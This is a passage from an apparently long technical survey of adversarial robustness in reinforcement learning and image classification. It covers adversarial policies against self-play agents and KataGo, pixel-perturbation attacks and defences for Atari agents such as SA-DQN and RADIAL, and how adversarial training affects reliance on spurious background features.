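In all these experiments, the people who built the defence also decided where the opponent could interfere. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker that was just the other player in a game between two simulated robots, with no special access to the victim's sensors, commands or body.

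The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, which means practising against current or earlier versions of the other player. This training might be expected to make them robust, because their opponents were always trying to win. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps. The attacker could observe what the victim did but not look inside its network. Because a frozen victim behaves like part of the environment, finding the best attack means solving an ordinary Markov decision process.

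In one game, the victim is a runner trying to get past a blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games, while an attacker playing as the blocker stopped it in 86 per cent. The attacker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner stumbled without being touched. In a sumo game, where a player loses by falling, another attacker knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it.

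To find out how the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, false picture of where its opponent was. This blinded runner beat the attacker in 99 per cent of games, but a normal blocker now stopped it 78 per cent of the time, more often than before. So the attacker had been winning by using its body to put the runner's network into a state that led to bad actions, not by blocking well.

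The victim's internal activations, the numbers its network computes in choosing an action, support this explanation. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent. Activations from games against the attacker were the least likely under that model. So the attacker had deliberately created a distribution shift using only legal moves.

But unfamiliarity alone did not defeat the victims. An opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely as the attacker did, yet it won less than 1 per cent of the runner and sumo games, as did an opponent that lay limp. Both did much better in a penalty shoot-out, winning 30 to 50 per cent of games. A designer who tested the runner only against random movement would have concluded that it handled unfamiliar situations well. The attacker's training searched for the unfamiliar situations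 in which the victim fails, whereas accidents produce them only by chance.

Retraining the runner against this attacker cut the attacker's success to about 10 per cent. The runner then lost its ability to deal with a normal blocker, unless the retraining also included normal blockers. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over them. This may be partial progress, since the new attackers had to make physical contact.

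### The attacks on KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their games, so *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a stronger player would have similar weaknesses. It used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches more positions.

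The attacker could run a copy of KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained on games against a frozen KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones with more search. It first learned to make KataGo, playing without search, pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules, and it won 99.9 per cent of games this way. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbade such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

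Repeating the attack on the repaired program exposed a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware.

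The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three can't be ranked by strength. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attacker's trick from its game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other people have since used the same trick to beat several other leading programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a network trained this way that used only a little search. But after further training against the new networks, the attacker won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the ring.

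Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own defence, which had since been updated with newly discovered attacks. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board directly. They did this in case the weakness came from KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The table shows what new attackers achieved, with the 2023 result of Wang and colleagues in the first row.

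| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same with newer attacks added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round ring attack | 65,536 | 42% |
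| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Modified ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Even the lowest search level in the table is well above the 64 positions at which KataGo already plays better than humans. In the gift attack, a new kind of trick, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

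The defences made attacks harder. The attacker trained separately against the nine-round program won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 positions per move, and more training didn't improve that result. But this attacker had used less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on the program it attacked. The final-round attacker, which kept winning at high levels of search, had used 26 per cent.

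The nine-round program had learned to beat every earlier attacker, usually more than 95 per cent of the time. Yet nearly all the attacks that defeated it still used rings, with small differences in size, position or the stones inside. A person who understands the danger of one ring can defend against the others fairly easily, but the program seems to have learned answers to particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only its equal may never have a good reason to learn about such shapes.

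### What a trained attacker can show

Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, but real training stops long before that. The usual measure of the remaining gap is exploitability, the amount that the best possible opponent could win beyond the value of the game. If a trained attacker wins, exploitability is at least the amount it won beyond that value. If it loses, we learn much less, because a better attacker may exist.

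In the nine-round contest, for example, three of the earlier attackers did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look robust. The final attacker, after longer training, beat all those versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had got stuck, and that those versions had been no safer than the last one.

Training against a learned opponent protects an agent from the strategies that opponent found, and from others only as far as the lesson generalises. This was often enough for changes in mass and friction, which aren't chosen to exploit the agent's remaining weaknesses. But an attacker who can practise on a copy of the finished agent will search for those weaknesses.

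Retraining has run into the same problem outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that corrects errors in a quantum computer. The paper reports that retraining the network cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent, but that a new attacker then found a different weak point.

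Larger games do not seem to be safer. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an attacker who removes some of a self-play agent's legal moves in poker and other games. Choosing deliberately which moves to remove was 2.2 times as effective as removing them at random in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. The attacked agents did not recover with further training.

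The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates do not show how well its 2025 and 2026 successors would resist attacks. Tseng and colleagues did find that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, if someone finds a way to produce varied attacks with less computing power.

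Another option is to let the agent keep learning while it is in use. The attackers of the robots and KataGo all relied on a victim that stayed the same while they trained against it. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally freeze a model after checking it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. An agent that kept learning would be harder to attack, but the checks made before its release would no longer fully apply.

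## Atari agents trained to resist pixel attacks

KataGo's attackers could only place stones, so everything the program observed was true. Other attackers, like the one who reversed the vehicle's sensor at the bridge, falsify what the agent observes. Researchers have often studied such attacks on agents that play Atari 2600 video games, where the agent receives the screen as a grid of pixels and chooses a joystick move.

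Many of these agents use a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of every move from the screen image. The agent makes the move with the highest estimate. A pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255, and a person would hardly notice if every pixel changed by one level. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary DQN that won every test game of Pong 21 to 0, but the DQN lost every game 21 to 0 when an attacker could change each pixel by one level.

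### A false picture of a true state

Zhang and colleagues call their model of this problem the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, plus, for each state s, a set B(s) of readings that the attacker may show the agent in place of s. In the Atari experiments, B(s) contains every image in which each pixel is within ε of its true value. An ε of 1/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to one brightness level.

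For a fixed policy π, the value under the strongest attacker solves

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) ( r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) )

The minimum here is over readings ŝ, while in the robust Bellman equation it is over transition probabilities. Finding the best attack on a fixed policy means solving an ordinary Markov decision process, as it did for Gleave and colleagues, whose victims also had fixed policies. The attacker's action is to choose ŝ, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

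Finding the best defence is harder, as the three-state problem mentioned earlier shows. The states form a circle, and at each step the agent can stay where it is or move to the next state. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 and 1 for each step it stays in state 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one. The table gives the value of four policies under attack.

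| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

Without an attacker, the first policy earns 100 from every state. Under attack, a policy that is best in every state must earn 100 from states 2 and 3 and more than 0 from state 1. To earn 100, it must always stay in states 2 and 3. But if it ever moves when the reading is "state 1", the attacker can show that reading in state 2 or 3 and reduce the value there below 100. So no policy that uses only the current reading is best in every state.

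An agent with a memory can do better if it can observe its own rewards, which this attacker does not alter. It stays for one step and moves on only if it earned nothing. It earns 100 from states 2 and 3, and 99 from state 1 because it wastes one step there. Zhang and colleagues train agents that respond only to the current image, and leave history-dependent policies to future work.

### Keeping the same move on top

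The bound given earlier on an attacker's gain depends on how much the policy's action probabilities can change between a true state and a permitted reading. For a DQN, this change is 0 if the top-rated move stays the same and 1 if it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues limit each Atari reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so with a discount of 0.99 no two values can differ by more than 200. If no permitted image changes any move, the bound is 0, which rules out any gain for the attacker. Otherwise it is about 19,800, which guarantees nothing because the gain can't exceed 200 anyway. The bound still suggests training the agent to keep the same top-rated move for every permitted image.

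Their method, SA-DQN, adds a penalty for each state:

max( max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ], −c )

Here a\* is the top move for the true image and c is a small positive number. The penalty reaches its minimum, −c, when a\* leads every other move by at least c on every permitted image. Because the experiments used Double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimates of value, some later work calls the method SA-DDQN. Each training step works as follows:

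1. Draw a batch of stored frames and find the top move a\* for each.
2. Calculate the ordinary DQN loss, which measures how far Q(s, a) is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. Look for the permitted image on which another move does best compared with a\*.
4. Add a small multiple of the penalty to the ordinary loss, and adjust the network to reduce the total.

The third step can be done in two ways. Projected gradient descent repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most favours another move, bringing them back within the budget each time. This search can miss the worst image. A convex relaxation instead calculates an upper limit on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) that holds for all permitted images, though it may overstate the danger. In both versions, the network first trains for 1.5 million steps without the penalty. The budget then grows from zero over 4 million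 steps and stays at one brightness level for the last half million.

Agents trained with the relaxation scored almost the same with and without the attack in Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. In Pong, the calculation also proved that no permitted change to the image could alter any move in the test games, which guarantees the score in those games. In RoadRunner, it proved this for only 47.5 per cent of moves. Attacking half of the frames during training, without a penalty, worked much worse. The resulting Pong agent scored 10 without an attack and still lost 21–0 under attack.

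As the bridge example showed, this kind of protection does not extend to changes in how the world, or here the game, works.

Another option is to train the attacker too. In 2021 Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and two colleagues published ATLA, which alternates between training an attacker to choose false readings and training an agent to cope with them. It resembles the method of Pinto and colleagues, but the attacker uses false readings instead of forces. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, tested ATLA and a penalty similar to SA-DQN's on simulated robots that observe positions, angles and speeds. On the half-cheetah, under the strongest of four attacks at the largest budget, the ordinary agent lost 399 of its 422 points of discounted return. The ATLA agent lost 259 of 346, while the agent trained with the penalty lost only 12 of 349. On the two-legged walker, the ATLA agent lost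 nearly as much as the ordinary one. In these tests at least, the penalty worked better than the learned attacker.

### Interval bounds in RADIAL

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a faster method called RADIAL in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. It calculates how much each number inside the network can change. Suppose a unit in the first layer calculates 2x − y from two pixels with values x = 5 and y = 3, each of which may change by up to 1. Its output is normally 7, but it can be as low as 2 × 4 − 4 = 4 or as high as 2 × 6 − 2 = 10. The next layer takes such intervals as its inputs, and so on, until the last layer gives a lower and an upper limit for the value of every move.

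This calculation takes little compute, but the intervals are often wider than necessary. It assumes the worst case for each of a unit's inputs separately, even though a pixel that affects two of those inputs can't be high for one and low for the other. Rectangularity led to the same kind of excessive caution in Iyengar's urn.

If the lower limit for the chosen move a is above the upper limit for another move y, no permitted image can make the agent prefer y. RADIAL therefore penalises overlap between the intervals. With D as the difference Q(s, a) − Q(s, y), or 0 if that is negative, the penalty for y is

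D × max( 0, upper limit of y − lower limit of a + D/2 )

The term D/2 sets a safety margin. Suppose a is worth 10, with limits of 8.5 and 11.5, and y is worth 6, with limits of 4.5 and 7.5. The gap between the intervals is 1, which is 1 short of the required margin of 2, so the penalty is 4 × 1 = 4. If y is instead worth 9.9, with limits of 8.4 and 11.4, the intervals overlap almost completely, but the penalty is only about 0.3 because choosing y by mistake would lose only 0.1. The training loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and these penalties.

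The table shows average scores from Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. SA-DQN and RADIAL both trained with a budget of one brightness level.

| Game | Ordinary DQN, no attack | Ordinary DQN, 1 level | SA-DQN, 1 level | SA-DQN, 5 levels | RADIAL, 1 level | RADIAL, 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 30 | 1,237 | 1,130 | 1,350 | 1,183 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
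| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | −19.8 | 21 | 21 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 44,445 | 23,820 |

RADIAL kept at least half of its score against attacks five times as large as those it trained for. Its training took 17 hours in total, compared with 35 for SA-DQN.

These scores depend on the attack used, projected gradient descent, which tries to change the agent's move without checking that the new move is worse. In Freeway, it sometimes raised the score slightly. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. At each step, they used the intervals to list every move that a permitted image might trigger, and made the agent take the one it rated lowest. When each pixel could change by one brightness level, SA-DQN's score in RoadRunner fell from 44,300 to 0 under this test, while RADIAL still scored 45,770. The 0 means that SA-DQN's 44,300 isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't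 prove that a successful attack exists, because the intervals may include moves that no permitted image would trigger.

Ordinary training can produce an agent less fragile than the DQN. An agent trained with A3C, a method that learns action probabilities directly, had no special protection but still scored 31,040 in RoadRunner when the attack could change each pixel by one level, compared with 34,420 without an attack. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to its different network design and partly to the randomness in its training. At five levels, it scored only 350.

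Oikarinen and colleagues also tested one change that involves no attacker. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, agents trained on 200 levels and then played new ones. Without an attack, RADIAL agents scored almost the same as ordinary agents on new levels in two games and 9 per cent less in the third, so the protection didn't help with unfamiliar levels but did little harm. They left changes in brightness and contrast to future work, and warned that terms such as "certified defense" can mislead people who don't know how narrow the guarantee is.

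### Brightness, blur and rotation

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested changes of this kind. They resemble what a badly adjusted camera might do, and producing them requires no knowledge of the agent's network:

- changing brightness and contrast, by replacing each pixel value s with αs + β
- blurring, by replacing each pixel with the median of the pixels around it
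- rotating the image by between 1.4 and 5 degrees
- shifting it by one or two pixels
- tilting its perspective slightly
- adding the artefacts that image compression leaves behind

Korkmaz measured the harm as

impact = (score without the change − score with it) / (score without the change − lowest possible score)

An impact of 0 means the change did no harm, and 1 means the agent got the lowest possible score. For example, compression reduced the ordinary agent's Pong score from 21 to −19.4. The lowest possible score is −21, so the impact is 40.4/42, or 0.96. All results are averages over 10 runs.

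The first experiment tested ordinary agents in BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot. Korkmaz compared the six natural changes with a standard attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which uses the agent's network to design the false image. In 24 of the 30 comparisons, the natural change did more harm, though often only slightly more. In JamesBond, the attack had an impact of 0.45, compared with 0.91 for the change in brightness and contrast.

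This doesn't mean that natural changes do more harm than the worst possible attack, because the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that makes the agent choose a different move, and that move may be nearly as good. The natural changes were also larger in some respects. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the settings suggest, the brightness change in BankHeist turned a mid-grey of 100 into 160, far outside a limit of one level. Korkmaz argues that such a limit is the wrong measure, and instead compares how an image-recognition network responds to the original and changed images, which approximates human judgements of similarity. On that measure, the natural changes were smaller than the attack in 27 of the 30 comparisons.

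The second experiment compared training methods in two games, with the same settings as before. The table gives the impact of each change.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
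| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This table gives little support for Korkmaz's conclusion that adversarial training makes agents less robust than ordinary training. Nearly every agent collapsed, so the settings were too severe to show which is most robust. SA-DDQN had a lower impact than ordinary training in five of the twelve comparisons, a higher one in four and the same in three. The only large difference favours SA-DDQN, which lost almost nothing to blur in BankHeist while the ordinary agent lost nearly everything.

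The better evidence comes from a third experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. Over a wide range of strengths, the ordinary agents kept more of their score than the adversarially trained ones. Raising the brightness by any β between 3.1 and 20 gave an impact close to 1 for the adversarially trained agent and had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. Yet the ordinary agent, a DQN, can fail when an attacker designs a change of one level per pixel, which the adversarially trained agent withstands.

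This result breaks no guarantee, because both methods trained for changes of at most one level and a shift of 3.1 is larger. It is still hard to reconcile with some of Oikarinen and colleagues' scores. If β counts brightness levels, an attacker with a budget of five levels could raise every pixel by 3.1, so an agent that withstood every such attack would also withstand this shift. RADIAL won every Pong game at five levels. Perhaps the gradient attack never produced uniform brightening, or Korkmaz's agents differed from Oikarinen and colleagues'. SA-DQN's Pong scores would be consistent with the result, because it won at three levels and collapsed at five, and 3.1 lies between them. Testing uniform brightening on the original agents would help settle this.

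### The frequency explanation

Korkmaz's explanation relies on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad patterns, such as the overall brightness of the screen, and high frequencies are fine detail. Korkmaz found that the Carlini–Wagner attack adds energy at high frequencies and that compression removes some of it. Korkmaz also found that changes in brightness, contrast and perspective reduce energy at low frequencies. On this account, adversarial training protects an agent against high-frequency disturbances but makes it more vulnerable to others.

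The brightness result fits the frequency explanation, because adding the same amount to every pixel changes only the lowest frequency. SA-DDQN's resistance to blur in BankHeist also fits, since blur mostly removes fine detail. But RADIAL, which trained against the same kind of attack, collapsed under blur in that game. Korkmaz also classes compression and rotation as high-frequency changes, so the adversarially trained agents should have coped with them comparatively well, yet they did worse when Korkmaz varied the strength of both. An agent could plausibly learn to ignore added detail and still depend on the detail that compression removes, but that explanation doesn't rest on frequency bands alone.

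Korkmaz's spectra describe the altered images and do not measure how strongly each agent reacts to each frequency. A better test would add one wave pattern at a time, at equal energy, and compare the scores of agents trained by each method. Work on image classifiers suggests a rival explanation, that adversarial training can make a network rely more on cues that only happen to accompany the right answer.

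### Choosing which false readings to allow for

Capping the change to each pixel makes the interval calculation and the gradient search easy, but it doesn't describe how cameras or attackers actually alter images. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an image-generating model to make realistic screens that show a different situation from the true one. These images can change pixels by far more than a small cap allows.

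The images in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* are still made by an attacker, not sampled from what a faulty camera would produce.

For robots, a single budget also has the drawback of treating all sensors alike. Chen and colleagues took an ordinary one-legged hopper, which scored 3,548, and added a constant error to one sensor at a time. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity cut the score to 415, while the score was 3,584 with the same error in the torso's angle. They therefore give each sensor i its own budget rᵢ(s), which can change from state to state. They aim to make the budgets as large as possible in total, provided that no attacker who stays within them can lower the policy's expected return by more than a chosen amount β.

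Chen and colleagues can solve this problem only approximately. In 37 of 48 tests, the loss from the strongest attack stayed within the chosen limit, but in one of the others the agent lost 128 points against a limit of 40. The budgets describe what a policy can tolerate, so a designer still has to find out how large real sensor errors are. The constant error, which a badly calibrated sensor would produce, is the closest the paper comes to a natural shift. That test covered only an ordinary policy, so it can't show whether adversarial training helps or hurts.

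Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, return to the idea of giving the agent a memory. They study an earlier method by Sun and Zheng in which the agent keeps a list M of the states it might be in:

1. Start with every state on the list.
2. After each reading, remove the states that could not have produced it within the attacker's budget.
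3. For each action, find its lowest value Q(m, a) over the remaining states m, and take the action for which this lowest value is highest.
4. Replace each state on the list with the states that the action could lead to, and repeat.

The original method uses this worst-case reasoning both to learn the values Q and to choose actions. Venkatesh and colleagues tested the two uses separately on a five-by-five grid, with a reward of 10 for reaching gold, −10 for hitting a bomb and −1 for every other step. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. They ran each agent against 21 trained attackers and with no attack, and took its worst result. Averaged over 500 training runs, this was −744 for the full method and −969 for ordinary Q-learning. An agent with the full method's learned values but the ordinary rule for choosing actions averaged −976, so most of the protection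 came from the worst-case rule for choosing actions. An agent that trained on attacked readings but learned and acted in the ordinary way scored close to ordinary Q-learning.

The threat model again made a large difference. The full method averaged −159 against attackers who could not see the agent's list and −435 against those who could.

With no attacker on this grid, ordinary Q-learning averaged 7, while the more cautious full method averaged −687 because the agent wandered until the 1,000-step limit in about 70 per cent of games. The list rarely shrank to a single cell, and the agent would not risk passing near the bomb. The rule did much better on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Applied to an ordinary network without retraining, it kept the maximum score of 500 under random sensor noise that had cut the ordinary agent's score to 291, but each decision took about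 34 times as long.

That noise could be accidental, but it stayed within the budget the agent allowed for. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test Atari games or changes such as blur and brightness. In principle, the same rule works with any set of permitted readings, including brightened or rotated screens. But a larger set would leave more states on the list, and on the small grid, three or four possible cells were already enough to stop the agent from reaching the gold.

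## Image classifiers that rely on background cues

The Atari agents choose moves directly from pixels. Many other agents have a separate perception stage, often an image classifier, which labels a picture as, say, "pedestrian" or "plastic bag". A wrong label can mislead the rest of the agent, as the false reading misled the vehicle at the bridge. Classifiers are also useful for theory, because with a simple linear classifier we can calculate exactly when training against attacks makes a natural shift more harmful.

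### Core and spurious features

A core feature, such as an animal's shape, determines the correct label. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. If the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, the classifier may learn to rely on the ground, which is easier to recognise than an animal's shape. It may then fail on a cow on a beach, even though nobody has attacked it.

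Waterbirds, a common test, consists of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The training images include 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so bird and background match in 95 per cent of them. Roder and Schweighofer trained a standard network, ResNet50, on these images. It labelled 93.6 per cent of the test images correctly, but only 74.9 per cent in the worst of the four groups. When they left out the mismatched training images, these figures fell to 68.4 and 33.4 per cent. Large general-purpose models can have the same weakness. CLIP, used without further training, scored 60.0 per cent overall and 31.5 per cent in its worst group. Qwen3-VL did better, with 86.5 and 70.6 per cent, but its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background.

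A robot can also learn to rely on irrelevant visual cues without a separate classifier. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. The arm's policy, a fine-tuned version of the model π0, turns camera images and written instructions directly into movements. When the researchers requested one task from the other task's camera position, the arm succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials. It often did the task associated with the camera position instead of the one requested.

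### Why an attack can favour the background

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that training a network to resist attacks can make it rely on the background more. Some researchers had argued that attacks succeed because networks rely on spurious features, which suggested that such training might reduce this reliance. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) had also reported early signs that networks trained to resist attacks represent images in a more human-like way.

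The linear model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The true number depends only on the core features and random noise. With unlimited data, ordinary training minimises the expected squared error and gives every spurious feature a weight of 0.

Now suppose an attacker can change the features by an amount of size at most ε. The furthest the attacker can push the prediction is ε‖θ‖, where θ is the list of weights and ‖θ‖ measures their size. If the features and the noise follow normal distributions, the expected squared error under attack is

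σ² + 1.6 εσ‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖²

Here σ² is the error without an attack, and 1.6 is a rounded value of 2√(2/π). Training against the attacker minimises the whole expression, so it will accept a larger σ in return for a small enough ‖θ‖. The right measure of ‖θ‖ depends on how the threat model limits the attack:

- An ℓ1 limit caps the total change across all features, and ‖θ‖ is the largest single weight.
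- An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each feature separately, as in the Atari experiments, and ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs.

This invented example has one core feature and one background feature, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between them is 0.94, and the noise has a variance of 0.01. Without an attack, a model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature and ignores the background has an error of 0.01. A model that puts a weight of ½ on each feature has a higher error, ½ × (1 − 0.94) + 0.01 = 0.04. The table shows what happens when ε is 0.5.

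| Limit on the attack | Furthest push, core only | Furthest push, shared weights | Error under attack, core only | Error under attack, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| ℓ2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| ℓ∞, background on three times the scale | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit, an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on the one feature that a core-only model uses. Splitting the weight between the core feature and the background makes a perturbation of the same size less effective. A background-only model would have the same weakness as the core-only model, so the best model uses both features. For the ℓ2 attack in this example, the best weights are about 0.63 on the core feature and 0.31 on the background.

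An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features fully at once, so moving weight to the background doesn't reduce the attacker's effect on the prediction and only adds error. The last row shows an exception. If the background feature varies on three times the scale, a weight of 1/6 has the same effect as ½ did before. A change of 0.5 in that feature then moves the prediction only a third as much, which makes the background worth using. In an image, a feature on a large scale is one that an attacker can fake only by changing the pixels a lot.

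If the correlation between the two features disappears, the core-only model still has an error of 0.01, but the error of the model with equal weights rises from 0.04 to 0.51. With the weights that work best against the ℓ2 attack, the error rises from about 0.03 to 0.24. In a simulation with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues also found that models using all five were consistently more vulnerable to broken correlations than models using only the core ones.

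Other work on regression supports this explanation without involving an attacker. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied a penalty on the squared size of the weights, often added to reduce errors on new data. To measure reliance on the background, they in effect put a truck in front of the sea and check how far the output still follows the label "boat". Without the penalty, this reliance averages zero. But the penalty that gives the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. An ℓ2 attack also favours small weights, so its similar effect is unsurprising.

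More data of the same kind would not help, because the calculation of Moayeri and colleagues already assumes unlimited data. But results for regression may not carry over to classification. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) studied a related conflict between a model's error under attack and its error without one. With unlimited data, this conflict remains in linear regression, but it disappears under an ℓ2 limit when a linear classifier separates two classes whose features are normally distributed. The prediction about backgrounds therefore needed a test on real classifiers.

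### Tests on trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 publicly available networks trained to resist attacks, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ten were ResNet18s and ten were the larger ResNet50s. Within each size, five networks were trained with different ℓ2 attack budgets and five with different ℓ∞ budgets. The researchers compared them with ordinary networks of the same sizes.

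Networks trained against attacks are less accurate even on ordinary photographs, so a fair test compares the fraction of its ordinary accuracy that each network keeps on harder images. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage to the whole picture, every network kept roughly the same fraction. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, often against unusual backgrounds. On ObjectNet, the networks trained against attacks kept a smaller fraction than the ordinary ones. These results fit the theory, because damage to the whole picture leaves the link between object and background intact, while an unusual background breaks it. But ObjectNet also changes the camera angle and the rotation of the object, so the difference may not be due to backgrounds alone.

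Two other tests change only the background. For ImageNet-9, researchers pasted cut-out objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of either the same class or a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much a network relies on the background. For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer on each network's fixed features, then compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds. The table shows how many networks had a larger accuracy gap than the ordinary network of the same size.

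| Test | Trained with an ℓ2 limit | Trained with an ℓ∞ limit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

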